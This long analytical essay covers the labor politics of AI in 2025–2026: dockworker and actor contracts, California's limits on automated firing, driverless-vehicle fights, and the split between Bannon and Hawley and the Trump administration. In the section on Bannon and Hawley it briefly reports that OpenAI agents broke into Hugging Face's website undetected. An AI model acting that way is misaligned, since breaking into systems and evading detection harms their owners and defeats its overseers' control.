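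The union and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the employers' group, settled shortly before a second strike deadline in January 2025. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports a 62 percent wage increase over six years. The union did not get the ban it had asked for. The contract forbids fully automated terminals until it expires in 2030, but defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction." It also forbids remotely operated cranes for moving containers between ship and shore. Employers may still install remotely operated cranes in the storage yard if an ILA member controls the movement of the cargo. Each of these cranes needs its own operator when trucks and ships are being served at the same time.

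The dockworkers therefore stopped trying to keep semi-automation out and negotiated over how many people must work with it. This protects them against cranes that run themselves, but less against cranes that let one person do more, because the one-operator rule does not cover hours when the terminal is serving only ships. Local negotiators decide the staffing for those hours.

### What the actors' 2026 agreement does

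The actors' next contract, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, came without a strike. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that 91.42 percent of returned ballots favored it. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the contract's unusually detailed AI terms. The table sorts the main ones by whether they forbid a use of AI, permit it or set a price for it.

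| What a studio wants to do | Terms | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Use an actor's replica during a strike | Not allowed where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work | Forbids |
| Show a child actor's replica nude or in simulated sex | Not allowed | Forbids |
| Build a replica from ordinary footage, without scanning the actor | Same protections as for a scanned replica | Permits, with consent |
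| Use a replica to dub an actor into another language | Consent needed for productions that start shooting from July 2027 | Permits, with consent |
| Alter a performance digitally within what the script called for | No new consent, but only a script the actor had received by the last day of shooting the scene counts | Permits |
| Use a replica that the actor already has | At least the daily minimum rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them | Prices |
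| License performances to an outside company to train a commercial AI system | Written notice to the union, and a meeting if the union asks for one | Permits |
| Cast a wholly AI-generated character in a human role | Notice, bargaining and possible damages | Prices, but sets no amount |

The rule on scripts closes a loophole in the 2023 terms, which let a studio alter a performance without asking if the result stayed within what was "scripted." A producer could have rewritten a scene after the shoot and altered the footage to match.

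The hardest argument was over wholly artificial performers, termed "Synthetics" in the contract. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, people expected the union to propose that a studio using a synthetic pay into a fund what it would have paid a human for the role. The studios refused to consider this "Tilly Tax," saying they had not yet used synthetics.

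The studios agreed that they "do not intend" to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value," a phrase the contract does not define. They must first notify the union and bargain, and they have to show that the synthetic performer adds value even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can take it to arbitration and seek damages larger than the human actor's pay.

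Arbitration could deter studios more or less than the tax would have. The tax would have cost a studio a known amount, the performer's pay. Under arbitration, a studio that broke the rules would expect to pay the damages multiplied by its chance of losing, plus the cost of any delay. Suppose a role would have paid $20,000, the union has a 40 percent chance of winning, and an arbitrator would award $40,000. The expected damages are $16,000, so the tax would have deterred the studio more unless delay cost it at least another $4,000. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is expensive for a production with a crew and a soundstage booked. He also argues that uncertainty itself deters studios. It will deter them less once arbitrators have ruled on a few cases and studios know what counts as significant value.

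The training clause is the weakest on the list, although it may matter most for future jobs. A studio can sell a library of performances to a company that will use them to build synthetic actors, and the union is entitled only to notice and a discussion.

Nearly 2,000 members of a health care union at HealthPartners, a Minnesota health system, won a joint committee with management to study how AI affects patients and staff, Union Advocate reports. Workers can raise objections through the committee, but it does not require the employer to act on them.

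### A clause in use

The dockworkers' contract shows how such a rule works, from the employer's decision to the union's remedy. A hypothetical terminal operator on the East Coast might want to spend less on clerks at the truck gate. Cameras would read the number on each container, and an AI program would check it against the appointment list and enter it into the terminal's computer system.

The contract blocks this plan as it stands. Recording containers and entering the data are jobs for ILA clerks, and employers may not use "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" for clerical functions. So the operator changes the plan. The cameras will still read the numbers, but a clerk will check every truck in real time and confirm the entry. Cameras of this kind change the clerks' work, which means the operator must follow a set procedure before it buys them:

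1. It writes to the heads of a New Technology Committee, on which employers and the union have three members each, and notifies the local union. The letter must cover the effects on safety and productivity, the number of people needed, any new work and the training.
2. The operator and the local union have 120 days to negotiate. The operator may demonstrate the cameras during that time, normally for no more than 30 days.
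3. If they fail to agree, the committee has 30 days to settle the open issues.
4. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days after the hearings end, and the ruling binds both sides.

The stages take at most 210 days plus the hearings, unless both sides agree to extend them. The union can delay the cameras and bargain over staffing in the meantime, but the arbitrator can allow the cameras over its objections.

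Suppose the arbitrator does allow them, and six months later the operator quietly lets the program enter the numbers without a clerk. Some clerks have "superuser" accounts, which let them see who changed each record but not alter it. One of them notices entries that no clerk made, and the union requests an audit. An outside auditor whom both sides choose must begin within 60 days and report within 30 days of finishing. If the auditor finds a violation, the operator owes $10,000 a day to the port's container royalty fund, which pays extra wages to dockworkers. The operator can dispute the audit through the grievance procedure. If it refuses to acknowledge a violation, the union may withhold labor.

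A penalty of $10,000 a day is $3.65 million a year. Assuming a clerk costs an employer $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, the penalty equals the cost of about 18 clerks, so a terminal that could cut 30 might save money by breaking the rule and paying. The right to stop work is therefore important, because an idle terminal loses far more than it could save on clerks. That right is an unusually strong remedy, since most American union contracts forbid strikes while they are in force.

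The clause combines human oversight with a guarantee of work. A clerk has to watch each truck live and "not from a recording," which helps catch the machine's errors and ensures that somebody is on shift. For the ILA, oversight and guaranteed work amount to the same thing, but in other jobs they are separate, as in the law on automated firing that California unions sponsored.

### State laws on automated management

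California's first No Robo Bosses Act passed both houses in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In February 2026, McNerney introduced SB 947, which analysts for the California Assembly described as a narrower version. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, and the state Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. The bill passed the Assembly by 53 to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, and Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026.

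California's No Robo Bosses Act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which draws on CNBC and the Guardian. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as a personnel file or a manager's evaluation. The worker must receive written notice that AI was the primary basis, a description of the data it used and the name of a person who can explain the decision.

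If a delivery company's software recommends firing a driver for slow routes, a supervisor would now have to look at the driver's record, and might find that the slow routes were all in a flood zone. But the supervisor works for the company, and one who agrees with the software every time after a glance at the file may comply with the law on paper. Whether that is enough will depend on how the state labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it. The law gives workers an explanation and someone to hold responsible, but no share in the decision, and it doesn't stop a company from closing the whole department and using AI instead.

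Other new laws deal more directly with job loss. In February, *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, described a companion proposal for 90 days' notice of mass layoffs caused by automation. The package that Newsom signed requires companies to notify workers when AI causes a layoff, according to Bot Mutiny. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) also lists laws that keep clinical decisions with licensed health workers and ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. The bans on replacing people outright apply to public education. One protects California State University faculty, and another requires public school employees and contractors to be human.

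Observers disagreed about how much labor had won. CalMatters first titled its 2026 article *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*, then changed "only some" to "most." Merchant, who welcomed the laws, noted that they are among the few AI labor protections in the country. Minnesota's legislature, for example, adjourned in May without passing any, although a researcher had urged its labor committee to act on surveillance, automated employment decisions and displacement. Unions also have to defend the state laws they win. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute joined more than 40 labor and civil rights organizations in a letter urging Congress not to override them, according to The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*.

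### Driverless vehicles

The Teamsters, the union best known for representing truck drivers, want states to require a human operator in autonomous vehicles and to let towns set their own rules. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) counted at least eight states, including New York and Virginia, where bills that would help the driverless car industry had stalled by May 2026. It credited the delays to labor groups with ties to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, which raised concerns about road safety and local control as well as jobs.

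The Massachusetts governor's office planned to include language legalizing driverless ride services such as Waymo in an economic development bill, but dropped it after meeting labor leaders, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. The meeting included the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 Uber and Lyft drivers and other gig workers.

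Requiring a human on board has proved much harder. In 2025 Colorado's legislature voted 55 to 9 and 27 to 8 for a bill requiring one in autonomous trucks. Governor Jared Polis vetoed it, writing that it could hold back technology that makes roads safer, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. He vetoed another bill on automated commercial vehicles in May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026). California Governor Gavin Newsom rejected bills against driverless heavy trucks in 2023 and 2024, Safety+Health noted. California's motor vehicle department has since written rules that let companies apply to test and deploy such trucks. The Teamsters sued over those rules in August 2026, and DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, expects the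 case to trouble the state's next governor. In October the mayor of Minneapolis vetoed an ordinance that would have required human monitors in the driver's seats of robotaxis, according to KYMA's *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026).

The difference comes partly from how legislatures work. A union can stop a bill by winning over one committee chair or one governor, but to pass a bill it has to win at every stage. Governors Polis and Newsom, who blocked such bills, are both Democrats. Where state law already allows driverless vehicles, stopping new bills does not help drivers.

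### Whom workers trust, and who paid to ask

Unions cite polls to argue that they are the right organizations to handle AI. The best-known result comes from David Binder Research's April 2026 survey, which oversampled union members. People's World reports that 38 percent of voters rated unions positively on AI and jobs, compared with 17 percent for the Democratic Party, 10 percent for the Republicans and 6 percent for employers. The AFL-CIO concluded that working people "overwhelmingly trust unions" to deliver protections.

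The federation advertises a net score of +26 for unions, with 38 percent of voters rating them positively and 12 percent negatively, but the other half of the sample gave neither answer. Unions rated better than the other groups, but those groups rated poorly.

The AFL-CIO also commissioned the poll and chose which results to publish. The poll tested the federation's own program, and the most popular item, requiring a human to make the final decision on matters affecting individual workers, won 95 percent support. Nothing in the published results suggests that respondents heard about any drawbacks, such as slower decisions or higher prices, and proposals usually poll well when no drawbacks are mentioned. An earlier Binder survey for the federation, of 2,473 workers in August 2025, found that 51 percent of those who trusted neither party still trusted unions, according to an Amalgamated Transit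 Union (ATU) presentation. That question asked about trust in general, and the federation helped conduct that survey too.

Part of the claim has independent support, since the AP-NORC survey also found that neither party has much public trust on AI. The evidence that voters would instead turn to unions comes from union-sponsored polls.

### Disagreements within the labor left

Construction unions, or building trades, have a direct interest in the AI industry's growth because their members wire, plumb and erect data centers. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported from the AFL-CIO's June convention that unions saw opportunities for union labor in data centers and other AI projects, but faulted both parties for failing to protect workers from the consequences. With 65 member unions, the AFL-CIO has to represent both electricians who can earn a good living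 building data centers and call-center workers whose jobs are replaced by the AI that runs in them. This may be why the Workers First principles propose rules for using AI but no limit on building data centers. Such a limit is a popular demand at protests, so leaving it out could make an alliance with protesters harder.

Dockworkers' unions have also taken different approaches to automation. The ILA struck against it on the East Coast, while the ILWU, the West Coast union, has allowed employers to automate terminals since 2008 in return for what PMA (2025), a fact sheet from the Pacific Maritime Association, calls "substantial benefits." The association represents the employers and has a reason to praise the deal, but the contract does include a pay guarantee and training. Unions with less power at their workplaces can neither resist automation this way nor trade their consent for benefits.

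Some writers and scholars on the labor left object to the forecasts themselves. Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, who wrote *The AI Con*, treat warnings of machine takeover and promises of AI-made abundance as two versions of the same exaggeration. In their view, both make the companies' products seem more powerful than they are and draw attention away from the harm they already do. When Hanna was the guest on Hayes's podcast, Hayes introduced the episode by saying that employers use AI to surveil and devalue workers far more often than to eliminate them.

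The same suspicion extends to forecasts of mass unemployment. *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, a December 2026 article by Conor Lynch in *In These Times*, argues that outlandish predictions have fueled the investment boom. Lynch points out that Anthropic, in the filing that announced its plan to go public, heavily implied that its potential market was worth $40 trillion a year, a figure derived largely from the wages of the world's knowledge workers. On this view, a union leader who repeats the industry's predictions of displacement helps sell its shares.

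The critics are right that AI companies profit when investors expect them to replace workers, but that motive doesn't make the prediction false. The argument about motive is weaker for AI takeover than for job loss. Investors may pay for a machine that does an accountant's work, but a machine that nobody can shut down is a liability, and warnings about one invite regulation. The claim that the products are weaker than advertised has also become harder to defend as models have improved. These objections don't affect Lynch's point that workers lose through displacement if the technology delivers what investors expect and through a recession if it does not. Unions can accept that without deciding how capable AI will become, and their contracts already work the same way. The ILA's ban on AI clerks, for example, applies however well the software performs.

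## The populist right's alarm and the Trump administration's answer

Unions can negotiate contract terms on AI, but Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley have no employer to bargain with, so they want the federal government to restrain AI companies. Their party has controlled the federal government since January 2025, but President Donald Trump says AI will create more jobs than it eliminates, and he has tried to stop states from regulating it.

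### Who loses work and who profits

In May 2025 Bannon told Axios that AI would gut entry-level administrative, managerial and technical jobs for people under 30. That December he warned Trump that a fast, lightly regulated expansion of AI was a trap that would unite the left and the right against him, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025). Some of Trump's most committed supporters feared that AI and AI-powered robots would take working-class jobs before the country could prepare workers.

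A language model can already draft a junior analyst's report, but replacing a roofer would take a machine that can climb and carry. Blue-collar workers in the Quinnipiac poll were also less afraid of losing their own jobs than white-collar workers were. Bannon is therefore often speaking for people who do not yet feel threatened.

His argument depends on how fast the jobs disappear. An occupation that loses half its jobs in five years shrinks by about 13 percent a year. If careers last 40 years, only about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so most of the cuts would have to come from layoffs or people quitting. Spread over 30 years, the same loss would be about 2.3 percent a year. Retirements could cover that, although young people would find few openings.

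Hawley has made a harsher and a milder version of the case. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he said that the AI revolution was working against the working man. In June 2026 he wrote in The Free Press that AI is a tool that people can use for good or ill, and that the country cannot leave the choice to "the venture capitalists and the engineers in Palo Alto." Tony's Kansas City's *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (2026) reprints the passage. The milder version is easier to defend because Hawley only has to show that companies left to themselves will choose badly for workers, not that AI will cause mass unemployment.

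Bannon is blunter about who profits. In a New York Times interview in early 2025, quoted in Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting'*, he called the technology executives around Trump "oligarchs" who believe in "technofeudalism." The term suggests an economy in which a few owners of technology have power over everyone else, as lords once had over tenants. Shepard and Birnbaum report that in September 2026 he accused AI chief executives of wanting to keep the gains and "socialize all the risk" with the American people, including through bailouts. Job loss fits this complaint because when a company replaces its claims clerks with AI, its shareholders keep the saved wages while taxpayers help pay for the clerks' unemployment benefits.

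Bannon and Hawley distrust the companies for different reasons. Bannon considers them opportunistic. He told the Times that technology executives joined Trump's movement only because they saw its political power, and he mocked Facebook for converting late on election night. Hawley objects to their conduct. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) reports that he opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had gone undetected. The break-in is good evidence that OpenAI supervised its agents badly, but poor evidence about whether its customers will lay people off.

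Distrust of AI executives also complicates the populist argument about jobs, because if they can't be trusted, their forecasts are weak evidence. The most quoted forecast of displacement, the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, comes from Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies that Bannon accuses of exploiting the crisis. Critics on the left have pointed out that the forecast helps to sell shares, though Bannon could answer that Amodei knows what his product can do and has little reason to frighten the public. The populist case is stronger when it rests on layoffs and hiring records rather than on Amodei's forecast.

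### What the state should do

At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Hawley called for making technology firms liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had already pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

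Bannon prefers that Trump act alone. At the September event where he followed Bernie Sanders onstage, he argued that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while." An executive order is quicker, but the next president can revoke it, and it can't create a new right to sue. Bannon's plan also depends on persuading Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax the day before the event.

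### Compared with trade and immigration

Bannon's complaint about AI closely resembles his complaint about trade. In April 2025 he told NPR host Inskeep (2025) that high-value manufacturing had to come back so that one job could support a family and a spouse could stay home to raise the children. Hawley's Free Press essay lists vocational work and strong communities among the values worth preserving. Both men treat a job as the basis of a household and a town as well as a source of income, so a monthly check for displaced workers, which some AI executives have suggested, would not satisfy them.

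In the populist account, companies kept the savings from moving factories abroad and hiring cheaper immigrant workers. The proposed remedies are tariffs and tighter border enforcement, neither of which would affect an insurer that replaces its clerks with American software. To stop the insurer, populists have to restrict an American company at home, which is more often a demand of the left. Bannon has accepted that. He sides with progressives on AI and data centers despite their disagreements over immigration, because he considers AI the "defining issue" of the future, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*.

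Vice President JD Vance used immigration to argue the opposite. In a March 2025 speech at a summit hosted by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, he called cheap labor a crutch that had kept American companies from innovating. He argued that companies that can't move production abroad or bring in cheaper workers have to make their existing workers more productive. A grower who can no longer hire pickers, for example, buys a picking machine and pays a local mechanic well to run it. In Vance's account, technology and immigration limits both favor American workers, though Bannon's objection would apply if machines also replaced workers like the mechanic.

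Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also linked immigration to jobs, without mentioning AI. Responding to a weak jobs report in August 2026, he said that after deportations and the closing of the border, "we don't need to produce as many jobs," according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. His arithmetic is right. A labor force of 170 million that grows by 1 percent a year needs about 140,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady, and one that has stopped growing needs none. But this holds only if citizens take the jobs that immigrants leave, and a laid-off copywriter, for example, is unlikely to go to work in a meatpacking plant. The economist Dean Baker pointed out in reply that the employment rate of native-born people had fallen by about a percentage point.

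### The administration's case that AI will help workers

Vance set out the administration's position at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He promised a "pro-worker growth path" and rejected the idea that AI would inevitably automate away the labor force. In July the White House published its strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. The Department of Labor praised it the same day as proof that workers would be "central" to AI policy, citing its sections on empowering workers and training people to build AI infrastructure.

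Trump's own argument is mostly historical. When Tom Llamas of NBC News asked him about AI and jobs in February 2026, he answered that people had also said the internet and robots would kill jobs. "And you end up, if you're smart, doing great," he said (Smith, 2026). His condition, "if you're smart," leaves open what happens to everyone else. A country can end up with more jobs after a wave of automation even if many displaced workers never earn as much again.

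In the same interview, Trump told Llamas that more Americans were working than ever before and that this "kills that question," according to Tampa Free Press' *Trump Claps Back At NBC News Host*. This is a weak reply because the number of workers tends to rise with the population. PolitiFact checked the claim and found employment high but not at a record. In February 2026, 80.7 percent of people of prime working age had jobs, compared with 81.9 percent in early 2000.

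By May, Trump conceded to small-business owners at the White House that people who said AI would take jobs were "probably right, maybe a little bit," but he said it would also create many, as Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs* (2026) reported. In September, while defending data centers, he said AI would create "millions and millions" of jobs, according to Tech Times UK's *Trump Says AI Will Create 'Millions and Millions' of Jobs* (2026). Some of those jobs are real, since data centers need electricians, plumbers and power plants. But a data center employs far more people during construction than afterward, and few of the clerks whom AI displaces could take an electrician's job.

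### The economics of augmentation

These remarks rely on the usual argument for augmentation. Companies can afford higher wages because each worker produces more, and they keep or add staff if AI makes a service cheaper and customers buy enough more of it.

Suppose that wages are a firm's only cost, that they stay the same, and that competition forces the firm to pass every saving on to customers. If AI makes each worker 25 percent more productive, the price falls by 20 percent. Employment equals output divided by output per worker, so the firm adds workers only if customers respond by buying over 25 percent more.

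Economists describe how strongly customers respond to prices with the elasticity of demand, written ε. If it is constant, employment is multiplied by 1.25 to the power of ε − 1:

- When ε is 2, output grows by 56 percent and employment by 25 percent.
- When ε is 1, output grows by exactly 25 percent and employment does not change.
- When ε is 0.5, output grows by only 12 percent and employment falls by about 11 percent.

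Companies might buy far more software if it became cheap to write, so programmers could plausibly be in the first group. People don't file more tax returns when accountants become cheaper. The administration's optimism is therefore reasonable for some occupations and unreasonable for others, and Trump has not said which are which. The model also depends on people still doing part of the work. If AI does all of it, customers can buy more without companies hiring anyone.

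Vance's favorite example is the bank teller. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times, he recalled predictions from the 1970s that cash machines would put tellers out of work, and said that the country now had more tellers than before. Cash machines did reduce the number of tellers each branch needed, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Then customers began to bank on their phones and needed branches less. Teller employment has fallen by more than a third since the late 2000s. Augmentation preserved teller jobs for decades but not permanently, so the example supports Bannon's argument more than Vance intended.

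Conservative supporters of the administration argue that the evidence from the first years of AI supports its position. *AI and the Labor Market*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that predictions of mass unemployment have not come true and that any net effect on employment is probably positive. Leamer (2026) went further in the Washington Examiner, arguing in *The ‘AI kills jobs’ myth is collapsing* that AI was driving hiring and exposing a shortage of workers. In October, Hallas (2026) reported in the same newspaper, in *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions*, that some experts thought AI's record on jobs was much better than the forecasts, even in the industries most exposed to it. Bannon's warning is about the next few years, however, so a good record so far counts against it only to the extent that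 AI's abilities stay roughly as they are.

### What workers have received

The administration's program for workers is mostly training. According to Hujber's summary, the White House's Action Plan called for teaching people to use AI, studying its effects on the labor market and retraining workers. The plan also proposed an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department to measure those effects. An April 2025 executive order had already set a goal of more than a million new apprentices a year.

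The White House's AI plan includes no rules for employers. Lawyers who read it told Bloomberg Government that it omits discrimination, pay and other legal problems that arise when companies use AI on their staff. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) describes the omission as a departure from the Biden administration, which had taken up worker protection. A union member whose employer scores her with software might get AI training under the plan, but no other help.

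Federal measurement of AI's effects on work also seems to have lagged. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that a year after the White House proposed the research hub, two senators, one from each party, were still asking for more and better data. The America First Policy Institute also recommended that the Labor Department improve its tracking. This weakens the administration's claim that the danger is small, since the government would have trouble detecting a large one.

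The most populist idea, government equity stakes in AI firms, came in June 2026. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reported from Philadelphia that officials were considering such stakes as AI layoffs alarmed voters, and that Trump was preparing to host the firms' leaders. Trump's talk of equity surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. A stake would address Bannon's complaint that the companies keep all the gains, since the public would share in dividends and rising share prices. But it would also give the government a financial interest in the companies' success at replacing workers, and it would not help displaced workers unless Congress gave them some of the money.

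### The campaign against state laws

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop states from regulating AI in the spring of 2025, when House members attached a ten-year ban to Trump's budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop it. Hawley opposed it too, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later that month, the White House recommended in its Action Plan that federal AI money be steered away from states with burdensome rules.

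On December 11, 2025, three days after AlterNet relayed Bannon's warning about a trap, Trump bypassed Congress and signed an executive order on state AI laws. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it found onerous. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money.

An executive order can't cancel a state law, so California's new limits on automated firing stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. The threat of a federal lawsuit and a loss of broadband money may still lead legislatures in smaller states to leave bills in committee.

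The administration justifies the campaign by arguing that companies can't serve a national market under fifty sets of rules. That argument is serious when applied to rules on how developers build models, since a company can't easily train a separate model for each state. It is much weaker for employment law, because national employers already manage different minimum wages and workplace rules in each state. Requiring companies to tell workers when AI causes a layoff would add some paperwork.

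### The two positions side by side

| Question | Bannon and Hawley | The Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI take jobs? | Yes, unless the government sets rules | "Maybe a little bit," but it will create many more |
| Which jobs? | Entry-level office jobs, and working-class jobs as robots improve | No list of threatened jobs; officials stress new ones in construction, energy and manufacturing |
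| When? | Within years, before the country can prepare | No date; Trump cites earlier fears that did not come true |
| Who pays? | Workers and taxpayers, while the companies keep the gains | The government funds retraining, and may take stakes in AI firms |
| May Washington slow the companies? | Yes, through liability (Hawley) or presidential action (Bannon) | No, because China would take the lead |

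The administration's best reply to the populists is that restricting AI would help China. If Congress stopped American insurers from automating claims, a foreign company with Chinese AI could process them more cheaply, and the clerks might lose their jobs anyway. The country would also lose the industry that builds the software. Populists who blame foreign competition for closed factories should find this persuasive. But the reply fails against rules that do not slow anyone down much, such as liability for damage or notice of layoffs. These would not hand the race to China, and the administration has not shown otherwise.

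The populists can attack the condition in Trump's remark. An economy can recover from automation while particular towns do not, and Trump won the presidency in 2016 partly with the votes of places that had heard the same promise about trade. They can also argue that waiting for proof is risky, because by the time mass displacement appears in the employment figures, the people who lost their jobs will need help at once, and a retraining program takes years to build. The administration would answer that governments that act on every alarming forecast do definite harm to prevent harm that may never happen.

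I expect evidence on the pace of job loss to move reasonable people on either side. If employment in exposed occupations fell by several percent a year while the economy grew, the administration's comparison to the internet would no longer be persuasive. If employment in those occupations held steady for several more years while AI kept improving quickly, Bannon would have to explain why.

### Existential fears as "a hoax"

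Trump had conceded in May that AI would take some jobs, but he conceded much less about the danger of losing control of it. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay promising to slow work on the most advanced systems, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI endorsed it. On September 13, Trump acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

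The next day Trump abandoned even that. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote on his social network, Truth Social, and he called the belief that AI would take over and destroy the world another hoax to break. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes the post and notes that he compared the fear to warnings about climate change. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that he also said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." That evening he told a technology conference in Los Angeles by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over."

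Trump also asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. David Sacks, his AI adviser, attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated operation tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI. Another possible explanation is that the executives believe what they say. Bannon thinks the danger is real and the executives are exploiting it, so he can share Trump's suspicion of their motives without calling the danger a hoax.

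A Republican can therefore accept Trump's view of extinction risk and still worry about jobs, because Trump has never called job loss a hoax. Opponents of data centers can less easily separate their concerns from the ones he dismisses. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he saw a "SICK conspiracy" against both AI and data centers, so his accusation also covers a conservative who objects to a data center near her town, even if she has never thought about superintelligence.

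CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reports that Trump promised to create an "AI Force" and to allow no slowdown. On September 29 he announced that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord looks like a concession to people worried about AI, since reviews make little sense if the risk is wholly imaginary. But companies that police themselves can stop doing so, and none of the accord's announced terms concerned workers.

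### Which message Republicans follow

Republican voters are split on AI. In the NBC News poll that Smith reported in March 2026, 33 percent of Republicans viewed it positively and 33 percent negatively, while Democrats viewed it negatively by 56 percent to 20. Republicans' views on jobs are closer to Bannon's. At least half expect AI to reduce employment, and more than two-thirds suspect that AI companies want to replace workers. The pollsters did not ask Republicans to choose between Trump's argument and Bannon's with each man's name attached, and many might prefer Bannon's argument but still side with Trump.

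Officials have been more loyal to the president, although not on everything. The Daily Signal's White House correspondent, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, told Bannon in January 2026 that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI. In *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, Perrotta (2026) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen led the coalition that wanted to speed AI up, and that the other three had united against it. Trump's policy still followed Andreessen's coalition.

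In Congress, Hawley's "populist push" exposed a split with the president, according to a Politico report relayed in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that lawmakers would "potentially" need to impose guardrails but ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose the race." The strongest Republican resistance to Trump has been over state power. Governors who want to keep their authority over AI can side with Hawley on that question without accepting his claims about jobs.

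Large donors mostly backed the administration's side. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a rival network with major backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has a Republican arm and a Democratic arm. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate races.

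### The midterm elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping them. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general-election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

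Stan reports that most Republicans supported by either AI network in the closest races lost. The losers included candidates backed by Public First, so their defeats don't show that voters punished support for light regulation. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, which buys goodwill from future members of Congress but doesn't show whether the spending persuaded voters.

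Democrats campaigned heavily against the technology industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Some estimates put the spending at $60 million, or about $440,000 a race. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, argues that candidates would not have paid for the message without testing it first. That is probably true, though campaigns also copy one another.

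Job loss was not prominent in this campaign. According to Tech Oversight, the most common ads tied technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Others called for pauses on data centers, warned of AI's dangers, attacked its use in denying health care or promised to protect children. The group's summary of themes does not mention jobs. Bannon had predicted that AI would unite people against Trump, and to some extent it did, but electricity bills and favors for billionaires seem to have mattered more than unemployment. Late in the campaign, Democrats bought $4 million of AI ads against House Republicans in four swing districts. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) described the purchase as a test of AI anxiety. It might have isolated the effect if the party had also left comparable districts without the ads and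 published the comparison.

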